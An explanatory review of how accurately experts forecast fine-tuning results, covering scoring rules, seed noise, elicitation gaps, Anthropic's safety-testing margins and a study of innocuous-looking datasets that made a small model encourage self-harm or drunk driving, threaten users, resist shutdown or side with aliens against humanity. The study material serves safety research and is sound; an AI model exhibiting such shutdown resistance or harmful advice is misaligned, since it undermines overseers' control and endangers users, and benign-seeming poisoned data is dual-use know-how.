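# How well experts forecast the performance of fine-tuned language models on narrow tasks

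## What is being forecast, and how is a forecast scored?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one job, such as sorting radiology reports by urgency. The new model's score can't be measured until it has been trained and tested, but people have to decide beforehand whether the examples are worth collecting and the computing worth paying for. Researchers who study the risks of AI also want to know in advance whether extra training would give a harmless model a dangerous skill or worsen its behaviour in some unexpected way. Few studies have tested how well experts forecast the results of fine-tuning. Many more have tested forecasts of related quantities, such as scores on public tests, so it matters which quantity was forecast and how the forecast was scored.

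### Fine-tuning and the narrow task

A language model starts as a network with random weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine its output. Pretraining adjusts these weights on an enormous body of text until the network predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, well. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights further using much less data.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, divide the methods into two families. In supervised fine-tuning the data are pairs of a prompt *x* and a good answer *y*, often written by an expert, and training lowers the average of

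$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the answer *y* to the prompt *x*. The quantity is small when the expert's answer is a likely one for the model, so the training amounts to imitation. In reinforcement fine-tuning the model produces its own answers, a reward function *r* turns each of them into a number, and training raises the average of *r(x, y)*. The second method needs no expert answer to copy, only a way to tell better answers from worse.

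OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for the company's customers, describes a training loop that draws several answers to each prompt, grades them with a program, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. According to the guide, the loop can't improve a model that never succeeds at the task, because there are no good answers to reinforce, or a model that already has the maximum score. Knowing the starting score therefore helps a forecaster before the run begins.

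Either kind of training can change all the weights or only a few. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices *B* and *A* whose product is added to it, giving $W_0 + BA$. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. On RoBERTa base, LoRA trained 0.3 million weights and full fine-tuning trained 125 million. Over eight tests of language understanding, LoRA averaged 87.2 and full fine-tuning averaged 86.4. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but falls behind when the dataset holds more information than the thin matrices can store.

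A narrow task is one well-defined job with a measurable score, computed on test examples kept out of training. The score is often accuracy, the share of answers that are right. OpenAI's grading programs return a number from 0 to 1 and can give partial credit. When the cases of interest are rare, as in spotting forbidden posts, practitioners prefer the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that deserved flagging with the share of deserving items that the model flagged. One content moderation company raised its F1 from 86% to 90% by reinforcement fine-tuning, according to VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini*. A forecast that is off by ten points would not help a company decide whether to pay for a gain as modest as four points.

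The forecast may also concern a side effect, meaning a change in the model's behaviour outside the task it was trained on. The outcome is then often a yes or no, such as whether the model became more willing to deceive.

### One run, the best run, and the record

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), a study of how traits in the training data spread to other subjects, writes a fine-tuning run compactly:

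$$\theta_{m,c} = FT(\theta_m^0, S; c)$$

Here $\theta_m^0$ are the weights of the base model *m*, *S* is the dataset, *c* stands for the settings (such as the step size and the number of passes over the data), and $\theta_{m,c}$ are the resulting weights. Once the model, data, settings and test are fixed, anyone can find the score by doing the run. The same run with a different random seed gives a slightly different score, and this variation sets a noise floor under any forecaster's error.

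"How well could this model do at this task after fine-tuning?" asks for the best result over all the datasets and settings that somebody might try, so the answer depends on how hard they try. This is different from asking for the result of a single run. Experiments at Thinking Machines Lab show how much one setting can matter. The team tried LoRA matrices of sizes from 1 to 512, swept the learning rate (the size of each update) for every size, and kept the best curve. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning. Two forecasters are therefore predicting different numbers, and may both be right, if one predicts the result of a single LoRA run with the rate carried over from full fine-tuning and the other predicts the best result of the whole sweep.

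Elicitation is the effort put into getting a model's best performance through prompting, tools or fine-tuning. A forecast of the best achievable score includes a guess about elicitation, even if the forecaster doesn't state it. Such a forecast is also hard to prove too high. If the best run so far has scored 81%, a forecast of 75% was too low, but a forecast of 90% may be wrong, or the right run may not have happened yet.

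The record score on a benchmark, a public set of test questions with a common way of scoring, is further still from the performance of one fine-tuned model on a narrow task. The question "What will the top score be at the end of next year?" covers every model and method, including models that do not exist at the time of the forecast. The forecaster has to guess what companies will release, how much they will spend, and whether anyone will still care about the benchmark. What outsiders achieve by fine-tuning a company's model in 2027 also depends partly on whether that company lets them. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, even existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs on its platform from 6 January 2027, while other firms are expanding the same service, as Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes.

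Forecasts of benchmark records can be wrong about timing as well as scores. Suppose a forecaster expects a record of 80% by June, but the record is 68% in June and passes 80% in September. The forecast was 12 points too high for June, or three months too early for 80%. Such errors are only weak, indirect evidence of how well the same person could predict the result of a fine-tuning run from its dataset and settings. They do not prove that the person would be bad at it.

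### Measuring a single number

In an invented example, five experts read the description of a fine-tuning run and each predict the resulting model's accuracy. Their forecasts are 55, 62, 70, 78 and 90%. The model then scores 81%.

The median forecast is the middle prediction when the group's predictions are sorted, here 70. With an even number of people, it is the average of the middle two. People use it as the group's view because one extreme guess barely moves it. If the most optimistic expert had said 99 instead of 90, the median would still be 70.

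Dispersion is how far apart different people's forecasts of the same quantity lie. The usual measure is the interquartile range,

$$IQR = Q_3 - Q_1$$

where a quarter of the forecasts lie below $Q_1$ and a quarter above $Q_3$. For the five experts the quartiles are 62 and 78, so the range is 16 points wide. In small groups this figure is soft. Another common textbook rule takes the median of each half of the list, leaving out the middle value, and gives 58.5 and 84 for the same five numbers, a range of 25.5.

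The error of a forecast $x_i$ of a result *y* is the distance $|x_i - y|$, and the mean absolute error is its average:

$$MAE = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i - y_i|$$

The five experts' forecasts were off by 26, 19, 11, 3 and 9 points, an average of 13.6, while their median forecast was off by 11. Both numbers are fair measures of how the group did, but a study that reports one should not be compared with a study that reports the other. The error of the group's mean forecast (71 here, off by 10 points) can never exceed the average individual error. The median's error is also typically smaller, because high and low guesses partly cancel, but this is not guaranteed. If two experts had forecast the correct value of 81 and three had forecast 91, the median would have been off by 10 points and the average expert by only 6.

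An average error in percentage points also doesn't show where on the scale the misses occurred. A forecast of 95% for a run that scores 99% is off by four points, but the model makes a fifth as many mistakes as the forecaster expected.

### Measuring a probability

Many forecasts are probabilities of an event, such as "70% that the run scores above 80%" or "20% that the tuned model starts giving dangerous advice". A single such forecast is never simply right or wrong, and the standard tool for judging a series of them comes from the weather service. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the average squared distance between the stated probability and what happened. In the form now common for yes-or-no events,

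$$BS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Saying 50% every time earns 0.25. Brier's own formula adds up the "yes" and the "no" side and so runs from 0 to 2, exactly double, a trap for anyone comparing old figures with new ones.

What recommends the formula is that a forecaster cannot improve the expected score by shading the truth. Suppose someone believes that an event has probability *q* but announces *p*. The score they should expect is

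$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

Forecasters cannot change the first term on the right. The second is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper, and *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) develops the general theory, using scores for which higher is better. Most later work reverses the sign, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes, and lower is better in every formula here.

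Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the forecaster turns out to be right. To check it, sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability. If $p_k$ is the probability stated in group *k*, $n_k$ the number of forecasts in it, *N* the total and $\bar{o}_k$ the share of events in the group that happened, a calibrated forecaster has $\bar{o}_k$ close to $p_k$ everywhere, and

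$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - \bar{o}_k)^2$$

is close to zero. Brier gave a table of this sort for 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time. When they put it below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. They could tell wetter days from drier ones, but they were much too sure of the wet ones.

### Measuring an interval

An expert can also give a range: "I am 90% sure that the accuracy will lie between 55 and 85." Coverage is the share of stated intervals that contain the true result. Write $l_i$ and $u_i$ for the ends of interval *i*, and count 1 when the result $y_i$ lies inside and 0 when it does not:

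$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{l_i \le y_i \le u_i\}$$

About 90% of outcomes should fall within forecasters' 90% intervals. A much lower share means the forecasters were overconfident, and a much higher share means their ranges were wider than necessary.

Coverage alone is easy to game, since an accuracy always lies between 0 and 100. Gneiting and Raftery therefore recommend the interval score, which for an interval with stated confidence $1-\alpha$ is the width plus a penalty for missing:

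$$(u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\times(\text{distance by which the result falls outside})$$

At 90% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so each point by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds a penalty of 20 to the score. Three methods of making 95% intervals for a simulated series, tested on 100,000 intervals each, all covered the truth between 94.98% and 95.08% of the time. Their average interval scores were 9.55, 10.64 and 16.09, where lower is better. The method with the narrowest intervals on average came second because its intervals shrank to a point exactly when the series was most uncertain.

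Here are the five invented experts again, each with an invented 90% interval, and the result of 81%.

| Expert | Prediction | Error | 90% interval | Contains 81? | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 26 | 40 to 70 | no | 250 |
| B | 62 | 19 | 50 to 74 | no | 164 |
| C | 70 | 11 | 55 to 85 | yes | 30 |
| D | 78 | 3 | 70 to 86 | yes | 16 |
| E | 90 | 9 | 84 to 96 | no | 72 |

Two of the five intervals contain the result, so coverage is 40% when it should be about 90%. The average interval score on this one question is 106.4, slightly worse than the 100 that an expert who knew nothing would have scored by answering "0 to 100". The group's median, however, was only 11 points off.

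This evidence is too weak to call these people overconfident. They all forecast the same run, so a single surprise in it would make several of their intervals miss at once, and the five intervals can't be treated as independent trials. Even with separate runs, judging calibration takes a fairly large number of forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated expert gives 90% intervals for 20 unrelated runs, there is about a 13% chance that 16 or fewer will contain the result.

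### Why one good property does not bring the others

Accuracy, calibration and dispersion need not change together, as two variations on the example show. If all five experts had forecast 70, with a 90% interval of 67 to 73, dispersion would be zero, but the median would be as wrong as before and coverage would be 0%. Experts may agree because they know the answer or because they have read the same papers. If the five had instead forecast 61, 71, 81, 91 and 99, the median would be exactly right, but they would disagree more than in the original example.

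A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. One who learns that three in ten runs produce some side effect, and then forecasts 30% for every run, will be well calibrated but won't identify which runs are likely to have it. Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim as making forecasts as sharp, or concentrated, as calibration permits.

Dispersion and accuracy do meet in one measure, the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the absolute error to a whole spread of predictions. Treat the group as a distribution *F* that gives each expert's number equal weight, and let *X* and *X′* be two independent draws from it. Then

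$$CRPS = E|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X - X'|$$

The first part, the average individual error, is 13.6. The second, half the average distance between two randomly drawn guesses, is 6.9. Subtracting the second from the first gives a score of 6.7. If everyone had guessed 70, the score would have been 11, the error of that guess. On this measure, an unsure group does better if the spread of its members' guesses reflects their uncertainty.

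### Against what?

An error of 11 points is hard to judge without a simple baseline forecast to compare it with. Suppose the model in the invented example scored 50% before fine-tuning, and earlier runs of this kind had raised scores by about 25 points. A forecast of no change would be 50 and miss by 31 points. A forecast of the usual gain would be 75 and miss by 6, beating the experts' median and four of the five experts. Whether the group showed any skill therefore depends on the baseline, and only the second, harder one tests whether the experts saw anything specific to this run.

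Meteorologists put the comparison into a skill score,

$$\text{skill} = \frac{S_{\text{forecast}} - S_{\text{reference}}}{S_{\text{perfect}} - S_{\text{reference}}}$$

which is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one no better than the reference and negative for a worse one. In Brier's worked example, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, and saying "30%" every time would have scored 0.42. The skill is (0.19 − 0.42)/(0 − 0.42), or about 0.55. For the invented experts' median, with absolute error as the score, it is 0.65 against "no change" and −0.83 against "the usual gain". Gneiting and Raftery add a warning about comparing scores from different sets of questions, because the difference mixes the forecasters' ability with how predictable the questions were. A team that forecasts only routine runs will look better than one that forecasts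 odd ones.

The chance baseline also has to be set carefully when people choose from a list. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), people predicted which side effect a dataset would cause, and an answer counted as correct if it named any behaviour that the dataset induced. The study tested for eight behaviours, and by one of its two answer keys, 43 of the 64 datasets made the model resist being shut down. Someone who always gave that answer, without opening any of the datasets, would have been right for 67% of them, far more than the one in eight that a list of eight behaviours suggests.

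*Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which tests predictions of whether fine-tuning will make a model misbehave, compares its forecasters with seven simple baselines. One is a coin flip. Another, which is harder to beat, predicts the misbehaviour if more than half of 12 other models fine-tuned on the same dataset showed it. This baseline requires no insight into the new model, so an expert who cannot beat it has added nothing to what was already known from the other models.

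## What makes a fine-tuned model's score hard to predict?

A simple baseline shows how well someone can forecast without any insight into a particular run. The noise floor is the error that even the best possible forecaster would make, so it determines how much of the experts' error could be removed.

### The same run, three times

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several open models to reason in Greek. Accuracy barely changed, and for several weeks they blamed their training data and built five more datasets. They then trained one configuration of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of one of the two LoRA matrices and the order of the training examples. Testing added no randomness because the questions stayed the same and the models always gave their most likely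 answer.

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers missing the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or training recipe measured in the study. A forecaster who knew these three scores, but not which seed would be used, would do best to predict 76.2 every time and would still be off by 2.6 points on average. If scores followed a bell curve with the observed standard deviation of 4.4 points, the lowest possible mean absolute error would be about 3.5 points, and a calibrated 90% interval would have to be about 14 points wide.

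These figures are rough because three runs give only a very loose estimate of a standard deviation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for theirs. The pattern also looks more like an occasional collapse than even scatter.

Most papers report a different error bar, the one that comes from testing on a limited number of questions. For 1,000 questions it was about 3.4 points either way, and it gives no information about what the next training run would do. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ between two recipes when runs vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, at the usual 5% significance level and with a 90% chance of success, a researcher needs roughly

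$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each recipe. With $\sigma = 4.4$, that is about 11 runs each for a difference of 6.3 points and about 40 for one of 3.2 points. Few teams can pay for that, so a good deal of what experts believe about which recipe works better may rest on single runs that prove little.

Other studies have found seed effects of a similar size. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five seeds on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests. On three of the least stable tests, accuracy had a variance of 12 to 18, or a standard deviation of about 3.5 to 4.3 points. No seed, including 42, which many practitioners believe to be lucky, was better than the others on all the tests.

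*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured a harmfulness score. A small Llama model trained on the same data for four passes scored 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the random seed. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially in every case, though, so a forecast of only the direction would have been right each time.

Averages over several runs are also easier to forecast than single runs. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured cognitive biases in models fine-tuned with three different seeds. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another, but the averages correlated strongly with those of the original fine-tuned model. Other results hardly vary between runs. All three Greek runs produced models that reasoned in Greek, with median trace lengths of 132, 148 and 152 words, while the untuned model reasoned in Greek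 on none of 1,000 questions. An expert could have confidently predicted the language of the reasoning but would have had little chance of predicting accuracy to within two points.

### Which part of the error can anyone remove?

Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, put the noise floor into a general form. A task is a model, a dataset and a training algorithm, and its score *R* is a random quantity. The forecaster has some information $I_c$, which consists of what is known before training (statistics of the dataset, how well it suits the model) and whatever the first *c* steps of training have revealed, such as the early error curve. The best possible forecast under squared error is the average of *R* given that information. Its expected error is

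$$L(c) = E[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid I_c)] = \underbrace{E[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid I_\infty)]}_{\text{intrinsic limit}} + \underbrace{E[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid I_c) - \mathrm{Var}(R \mid I_\infty)]}_{\text{optimisation variance}}$$

where $I_\infty$ is the complete record of the run. The intrinsic limit is the error that would remain after watching the training to its end, for example because the scoring itself is erratic. The optimisation variance is the extra error from having seen only part of the run. It can't grow as *c* grows, because more information never makes the best forecast worse on average.

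The equation adds and subtracts the same term, so it holds for any task. The substantive claim is about speed. Luo and colleagues argue that once training has settled into a stable stretch, the optimisation variance can't fall faster than a power law, $Kc^{-\alpha}$. Each further step of watching therefore helps less than the one before. If a step costs $\lambda$, and $\gamma$ converts cost into units of error, the best point to stop watching and make the forecast is

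$$c^* = \left(\frac{\alpha K}{\gamma \lambda}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$$

Luo and colleagues call the optimisation variance reducible, which can mislead because partial training reduces it but more careful thought does not. For an expert who forecasts before the run, *c* = 0 and both terms apply in full, including all the variation between seeds.

Human forecasters also make an error that the formula leaves out, since it assumes the best possible forecaster. For a forecast *f*,

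$$E[(f - R)^2] = E[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid I)] + E[(f - E[R \mid I])^2]$$

and the last term measures how far the forecast lies from the average result that the information supports. In the Greek example the variance between seeds was about 19. An expert whose forecast was 5 points away from the average result would have an expected squared error of 19 + 25 = 44. Better judgement can remove the 25, and the 19 stays.

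To see how the two terms behave in practice, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned five open models of up to 8 billion weights on tasks that included judging the sentiment of film reviews, school mathematics, general knowledge and summarising conversations. For each task and each length of trial training they did 1,500 runs with different seeds, measured how much the outcomes varied, and fitted the floor and the decay rate $\alpha$. The tasks fell into three groups:

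- On sentiment classification, properties of the model and data nearly settled the outcome in advance, and a trial run added little.
- On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the floor was low but uncertainty lasted through long plateaus in training, so forecasts from short trials were unstable.
- Tasks with noisy labels or ambiguous supervision had a high floor, and no amount of watching helped much.

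Trials of 25 steps put 69% of tasks in the same group as the full analysis did. Trials of 100 and 200 steps both matched it on 90% of tasks, but the 200-step trials cost 71% more than the 100-step ones.

Even with 1,500 runs, the evidence for the grouping is limited. Luo and colleagues measured variation between runs, which they note is not the same as forecasters' error. They smoothed the curves so that uncertainty could not rise with longer trials, so part of the decline comes from the method. They also used the fitted floor and decay rate to assign tasks to groups, so the groups' clear separation on those two quantities does not independently confirm the grouping. The contrast between tasks seems most useful to a forecaster. A five-point error on a mathematics run may be close to the best anyone could do, while the same error on a sentiment run may show that the expert missed something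 knowable.

### Examples and settings

An expert's knowledge should help most with the training data, and the Greek project includes a small test of this. Kirouane and Petrocheilos scored their reasoning examples for structure, such as whether the text includes trying an idea, finding a flaw and correcting it. They trained one model on the highest-scoring 15,607 of 62,562 examples and another on a random sample of the same size. Before training, they recorded a prediction that the first model would score more than two points higher.

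Fine-tuning on the selected examples gave a score of 69.5, compared with 69.0 for the random examples and 69.5 for the full set, which was four times as large, so the prediction failed. But these were single runs with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so the gap between two runs of the same recipe would vary by about 6 points. The experiment can rule out a very large benefit from careful selection, but it could not have detected a true benefit of two points reliably enough to confirm it. The forecasters could have known about this limit in advance if they had measured the noise first.

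The order of the training examples mattered more. Half of the full corpus consisted of reasoning examples and half of direct answers. When the model trained on both halves in one pass, 12% of its answers lacked the required final line. When it trained on the reasoning half first and then continued on the mixture, 33% to 40% did. The only accuracy difference that held up in the seed test involved this second phase. It was 6.9 points, estimated over 15 independently trained models (p = 0.0008). Someone who knew only the model and the dataset could not have foreseen it.

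### What the model already knew

Forecasters can start from a model's score before fine-tuning, but that score depends partly on how much text resembling the test the model saw during pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this exposure "training on the test task" and argue that it can explain why one family of models seems better than another. Two models that both start at 50% may therefore have very different amounts left to gain from fine-tuning.

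In *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) propose fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them. They tested this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model for five passes over the data at three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. They then ranked the models on every benchmark and compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

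Without fine-tuning, the average $\tau$ between benchmarks was 0.52, so two benchmarks ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order. After identical fine-tuning, the average was 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average for NQ-Open, a test of factual questions whose rankings had differed from those of almost every other benchmark, rose from 0.23 to 0.74. A single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning, compared with 70% before, and models pretrained with more compute scored higher on it.

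Some of the differences between fine-tuned models could be predicted before any fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues ranked models by how well they predicted the text of Wikipedia articles, technical questions and scientific papers, all from 2025 and so newer than the models. The correlation between this ranking and the later fine-tuned rankings was $\tau = 0.78$ for base models, which have had no training in following instructions, but only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models. An expert choosing a base model could do quite well with this measurement alone, which takes little compute.

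Rankings do become more stable, but it is less clear how much this helps someone predict a score. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion weights, and it is easy to rank a model correctly against one 200 times smaller. The remaining disagreements are probably mostly between models of similar strength, which are the ones practitioners have to choose between. Zhang and colleagues also dropped six benchmarks because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Forecasters can't drop such cases in ordinary work. A forecaster who knows that model A will beat model B after fine-tuning also still doesn't know whether A will score 70% or 85%.

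### Format, and the chess experiment

A fine-tuned model can lose points because of how it formats its answers, even when it can solve the problems. One of the Greek models, built on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, scored 74.6% on mathematics overall but 92.2% on the answers that ended with the requested line. In another comparison, all 12 fine-tuned models seemed to get worse at common sense, by 3 points on average. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked the same questions in a more constrained answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points.

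The format of the question also matters. In the winter of 2023–24, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model gpt-3.5-turbo to play chess. They took about 6,000 human games, 500 games between versions of the chess program Stockfish and 300 games played by GPT-3.5 models, picked a random point in each, and had the model choose the next move. They counted illegal moves and used Stockfish to judge how much each legal move worsened the position.

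The prompts presented the game so far in two formats, and a human player would barely notice the difference between them. One put all the moves in a single message in standard chess notation. The other put each move in a separate message, as if the user and the model were taking turns.

Before fine-tuning, the rate of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to a little over 25% across the prompts that nearly always produced a well-formed move. Small changes in wording affected the results in ways that were hard to guess. Repeating the instruction after the moves improved the results a great deal, but adding examples of correctly written moves made them much worse. A related model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues a text instead of chatting, made illegal moves only 0.25% of the time as black and 0.1% as white.

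Fine-tuning largely removed the differences due to wording. The five models that received the game as one block made similar numbers of illegal moves and often chose the same move. The models that received it move by move remained a separate, clearly worse group. None of the fine-tuned chat models played legal moves as reliably as the untuned sister model. The quality of the legal moves differed in the same direction, but the gap was harder to see because that measure was much noisier.

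In the chess experiment, a trivial change of layout gave a better result than the move-by-move format. This contradicts a common assumption in safety testing, that any competent fine-tuning will bring out whatever ability a model gained in pretraining. On that assumption, a tester who fine-tunes on good examples with a reasonable prompt concludes that nobody else could get a much higher score from the same model without spending much more. A tester who happened to choose the move-by-move format would have wrongly concluded this.

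The experiment refutes the assumption as a general rule, but it covers only one model and one game, so it doesn't show how often the assumption fails. GPT-3.5 had probably seen huge numbers of chess games in standard notation, so the gap may occur only when pretraining used one format almost exclusively. As one reader objected at the time, more training examples might have closed the gap. The better format was also the obvious one, and a tester who tried both would have found it in an afternoon. The problem is greater for tasks with no standard notation, where nobody knows which layout to try.

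Random variation alone can also make one run's score a poor bound on the best of many runs. If scores were scattered symmetrically around their average with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the best of 20 runs would on average be about 8 points above the mean. If, as in the Greek example, runs usually land near the top and occasionally collapse, the best of 20 would be only slightly better than a typical run. How far the best run exceeds a typical one therefore depends on whether the noise is symmetrical, and three runs are too few to tell.

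### How much margin do safety policies leave?

Companies that build large models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and base their safeguards on the results. Someone who stole a model's weights could keep fine-tuning it for months, in formats that the company never tried. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that safety cases built on such tests rest on assumptions about what the tests can show, and argues that developers should state and justify those assumptions. To leave a margin for abilities that others might draw out of the model, a company has to forecast how strong those abilities could be.

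In Anthropic's 2024 evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus, its teams "informally estimated" what three more months of elicitation work would achieve with no further pretraining. They gave the model a roughly 30% chance of passing the warning threshold for autonomous replication, the ability to copy itself and keep itself running. They gave it a 30% chance of passing at least one threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 5% for cyberattacks. These thresholds, which Anthropic called yellow lines, were easier to pass than the tests for the dangerous abilities themselves. If a model passed one, the company would have to pause until it had stronger safeguards or better tests.

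The report gave one figure for each category. An Anthropic employee who had contributed to the estimates later wrote publicly that people might be reading too much confidence into the 30% figure. The employee had been thinking of the tests for the company's next round, which were still uncertain, while colleagues might have had the existing tests in mind. The published wording referred to the current thresholds. The 30% may therefore combine forecasts of different quantities, which makes it hard to judge its accuracy even in hindsight.

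In the same discussion, a critic asked how high the probability would have to be before Anthropic treated the line as already crossed, since its policy called for testing with close to the best available elicitation. The employee replied that the yellow line already included a safety buffer, and that the estimates were meant to guide research and would be distorted if a pause were tied to them. The point about incentives is fair, and a 30% chance of reaching a warning line is much less alarming than a 30% chance of reaching the danger behind it. But deciding how large the buffer should be also requires forecasting how much elicitation can improve a model's performance.

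Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024) says that better prompting and fine-tuning make it "impossible to guarantee" that testing draws out all of a model's relevant abilities, and that there is no clear line between trying very hard to elicit an ability and training the model to have it. It gives no probability, but mentions forecasting as a kind of evidence the company might use in future. At the time, Anthropic tested new models that had used four times the computing power of the last one tested, and re-tested its most capable model every three months to account for improvements in fine-tuning.

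The interval was longer by the time of Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card*. The policy then required new tests if a model was notably more capable, which meant either four times the effective computing, judged by automated tests, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition relative to Claude Opus 4, so the policy required no new evaluations, though the company ran automated ones anyway. A margin measured in months works if elicitation improves steadily and modestly, but the chess result shows that it can also improve in an afternoon.

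Anthropic changed the policy again in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, version 3.0 relies less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment in regular Risk Reports. If a new model is significantly more capable, Anthropic has to discuss how that affects the previous report. Mythos Preview scored at or near the top of many of the concrete tests, and Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risks remained low involved judgement calls. When a model already has full marks on a test, the test can't measure how much elicitation could still improve its performance.

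Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps the Risk Reports and includes a section on external review. Under a change Anthropic made in April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request these reviews and must approve the reviewers. Outsiders may therefore get to examine judgements about what further elicitation could add, which in 2024 rested on informal estimates by the company's teams.

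## How accurately do researchers predict what a fine-tuning run will do?

Estimates like the ones Anthropic's teams made in 2024 are hard to score because the forecasters may not all have been predicting the same quantity. A cleaner test is to show several people the same training data, ask them what the run will do, and compare their answers with the finished model. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, a November 2026 paper from the research lab Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, includes a test of this kind. It is the most direct evidence about human experts found so far, but it concerns side effects. The participating researchers had to say which behaviour a dataset would cause in a model, and were not asked to predict a score.

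### Twenty-one researchers and 64 datasets

The Transluce team wanted datasets that read like ordinary training data but change a model's behaviour in ways a reader wouldn't expect. One contains 150 everyday exchanges, on topics such as how to thicken a beef stew, why a printer won't connect and who designed the Hagia Sophia. After training on it, a small model encouraged self-harm, at least faintly, in 5 of 80 test answers. A model trained on another set, which included questions about taco meat and carrying the one when adding, suggested setting up a makeshift bar in the back seat for a night out by car.

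The study covered eight behaviours:

- encouraging self-harm
- encouraging drunk driving
- threatening the user
- resisting shutdown
- talking as if it were the nineteenth century
- acting distressed
- recommending academic careers over all others
- siding with a superior alien civilisation against humanity

For each behaviour the team picked eight datasets that had raised it in Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights.

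The 25 participants were recruited through research-lab channels. For each of nine datasets, they first saw ten examples and could open all 150, search them and take notes. After at least 45 seconds, the eight behaviours appeared in random order, and participants chose one and rated their confidence on a six-point scale from "guessing randomly" to "highly confident".

One of the nine datasets was an attention check, with examples that openly showed drunk driving or a nineteenth-century voice. The team excluded the four people who got it wrong. The other 21 each made predictions for the remaining eight datasets, 168 in all. They were thirteen PhD students, two postdocs, one other PhD holder, two master's students, an undergraduate researcher, a research assistant and a research engineer. Most were early in their careers, so the result may not carry over to engineers who have run hundreds of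 fine-tuning jobs.

### Why chance was 50% and not 12.5%

The team built each dataset to cause one target behaviour and counted a prediction as correct if it matched that behaviour. The researchers were correct in 35 of 168 predictions (21%). Picking at random from the eight options would have given 21 correct predictions on average (12.5%).

After the participants finished, the team found that many of the datasets caused more than one of the eight behaviours. To find out which behaviours each dataset caused, they trained the model twice more on each of the 64 datasets, with new random seeds, and tested every new model for all eight. A behaviour counted as induced if both new models showed it in at least three answers and clearly more than the untuned model did. Every dataset induced at least one behaviour besides its target.

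Under the second answer key, a prediction is correct if it names the target behaviour or any other behaviour that fine-tuning induced. The researchers made 105 correct predictions (63%) by this standard. But about half of the options were correct for the average dataset, so random guessing also did far better than under the first key.

| | Only the target counts | Any induced behaviour counts |
|---|---|---|
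| Right answers out of 168 | 35 | 105 |
| Share right | 20.8% | 62.5% |
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 49.6% |
| Margin over guessing | 8.3 points | 12.9 points |
| Always answering "resists shutdown" | 12.5% | about 67% |

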